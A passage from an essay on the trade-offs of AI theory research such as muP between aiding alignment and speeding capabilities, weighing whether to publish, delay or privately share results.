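0.01 × 0.50 × 1,825 days ≈ 9.1 days

That exactly cancels the programme's benefit, even though the chance of conversion is ten times smaller than before. A plateau would therefore change the decision greatly, so evidence about plateaus deserves more attention than the details of any one theorem.

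### Choosing the questions

Murfet said that he and his colleagues favour research directions whose likely contribution to alignment is large relative to their contribution to capabilities, but that they have no systematic way to judge this. The features that made μP usable suggest, as a rough guide, that a question is riskier if its answer would settle a choice that developers can test within days.

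By that guide, studying which trained behaviours survive a change in the data carries fairly little risk. Research on data selection carries more. A team can reduce that risk somewhat by testing its methods on examples that teach deception rather than examples that waste compute, though a capable engineer could then apply the methods to the latter. Predicting scaling exponents is a riskier topic still, but many people without safety motives already work on it, so one more researcher adds little to either the harm or the benefit.

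Christiano warns that a safety community that avoids anything that makes AI systems useful would lack the practical experience to carry out its own proposals. Theory can also stay wrong for a long time if nobody tests it in real training runs. Engineers found the weak points in the theory behind μP largely because they used it.

Where a theorist works may affect capabilities more than which theorems they prove. Christiano thinks safety researchers are more open to criticism for helping directly to train language models than for their work on RLHF. By the same reasoning, a theorist hired to improve a company's training runs probably advances capabilities more than one who publishes on the geometry of learning from a university. Funders can influence this by paying for positions outside the companies, though theorists in those positions would have less access to the largest models.

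### Publishing, delaying or sharing privately

Open publication lets other people find mistakes. Several of the most useful results about μP, including the experiments on alignment and weight decay, came from researchers who had no part in deriving it and could test it because it was public. Publication also lets safety researchers everywhere build on a result. But a published result can't be withdrawn from use, and every developer can use it, including the least careful.

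Developers still have to turn a theorem into a working recipe. Chickering (2025), in *The Spectral Maximal Update Parameterization in Theory and Practice*, writes that a correct implementation of μP could save millions of dollars on large training runs. People were still writing guides to correct implementation more than three years after μTransfer, which suggests that this step can take considerable work. A cautious theorist could publish the mathematics and the safety application but leave out tuned settings and efficient code. This would slow small developers most, because large ones have engineers who can work out the missing parts, and it would make the work harder for outsiders to check.

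Delaying the release of an efficiency gain hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive, unless they arrive during the delay. If a researcher holds back a 7 percent gain for a year, developers spend that year slightly behind and then catch up. A short delay is more useful for assessing the result, because the team can ask a few engineers whether it would help them and look for a safety application to release alongside it. During the delay, however, safety researchers who could have used the result go without it, someone else may publish it first, and a young researcher may lose credit that their career depends on. A funder who wants researchers to consider delay should be ready to judge them on unpublished work.

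A team that shares a result privately can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. Private sharing works best in a small group with a clear rule about who may pass the result on. But the group loses most outside criticism, and its members may overrate ideas that nobody else has tested. Results also leak when people change jobs, as they often do in this field.

Safety teams at large AI companies are often the natural people to trust with a safety result, because they have the models to try it on. But their colleagues train those models, and if the result turns out to save compute, the company may keep it to itself. If that company is already in the lead, a compute saving by a factor of 1.2 lengthens its lead by about two and a half months. The most advanced systems then arrive as early as they would have if the researcher had published the result, and only the competitors progress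 more slowly than they would have.

Whether it is better for one company to keep a result secret than to publish it depends on which danger one fears more. In the dispute about ChatGPT, Habryka worried most about drawing more companies into the race, which would make regulation harder, and someone with that worry might prefer secrecy. A longer lead might also give a careful company time to slow down and test its models. Someone who fears concentrated power, or doubts that the leading company would use the time to be careful, should prefer publication. To avoid speeding up anyone, a researcher would have to withhold the result from every developer, including those whose safety teams would benefit most from it.
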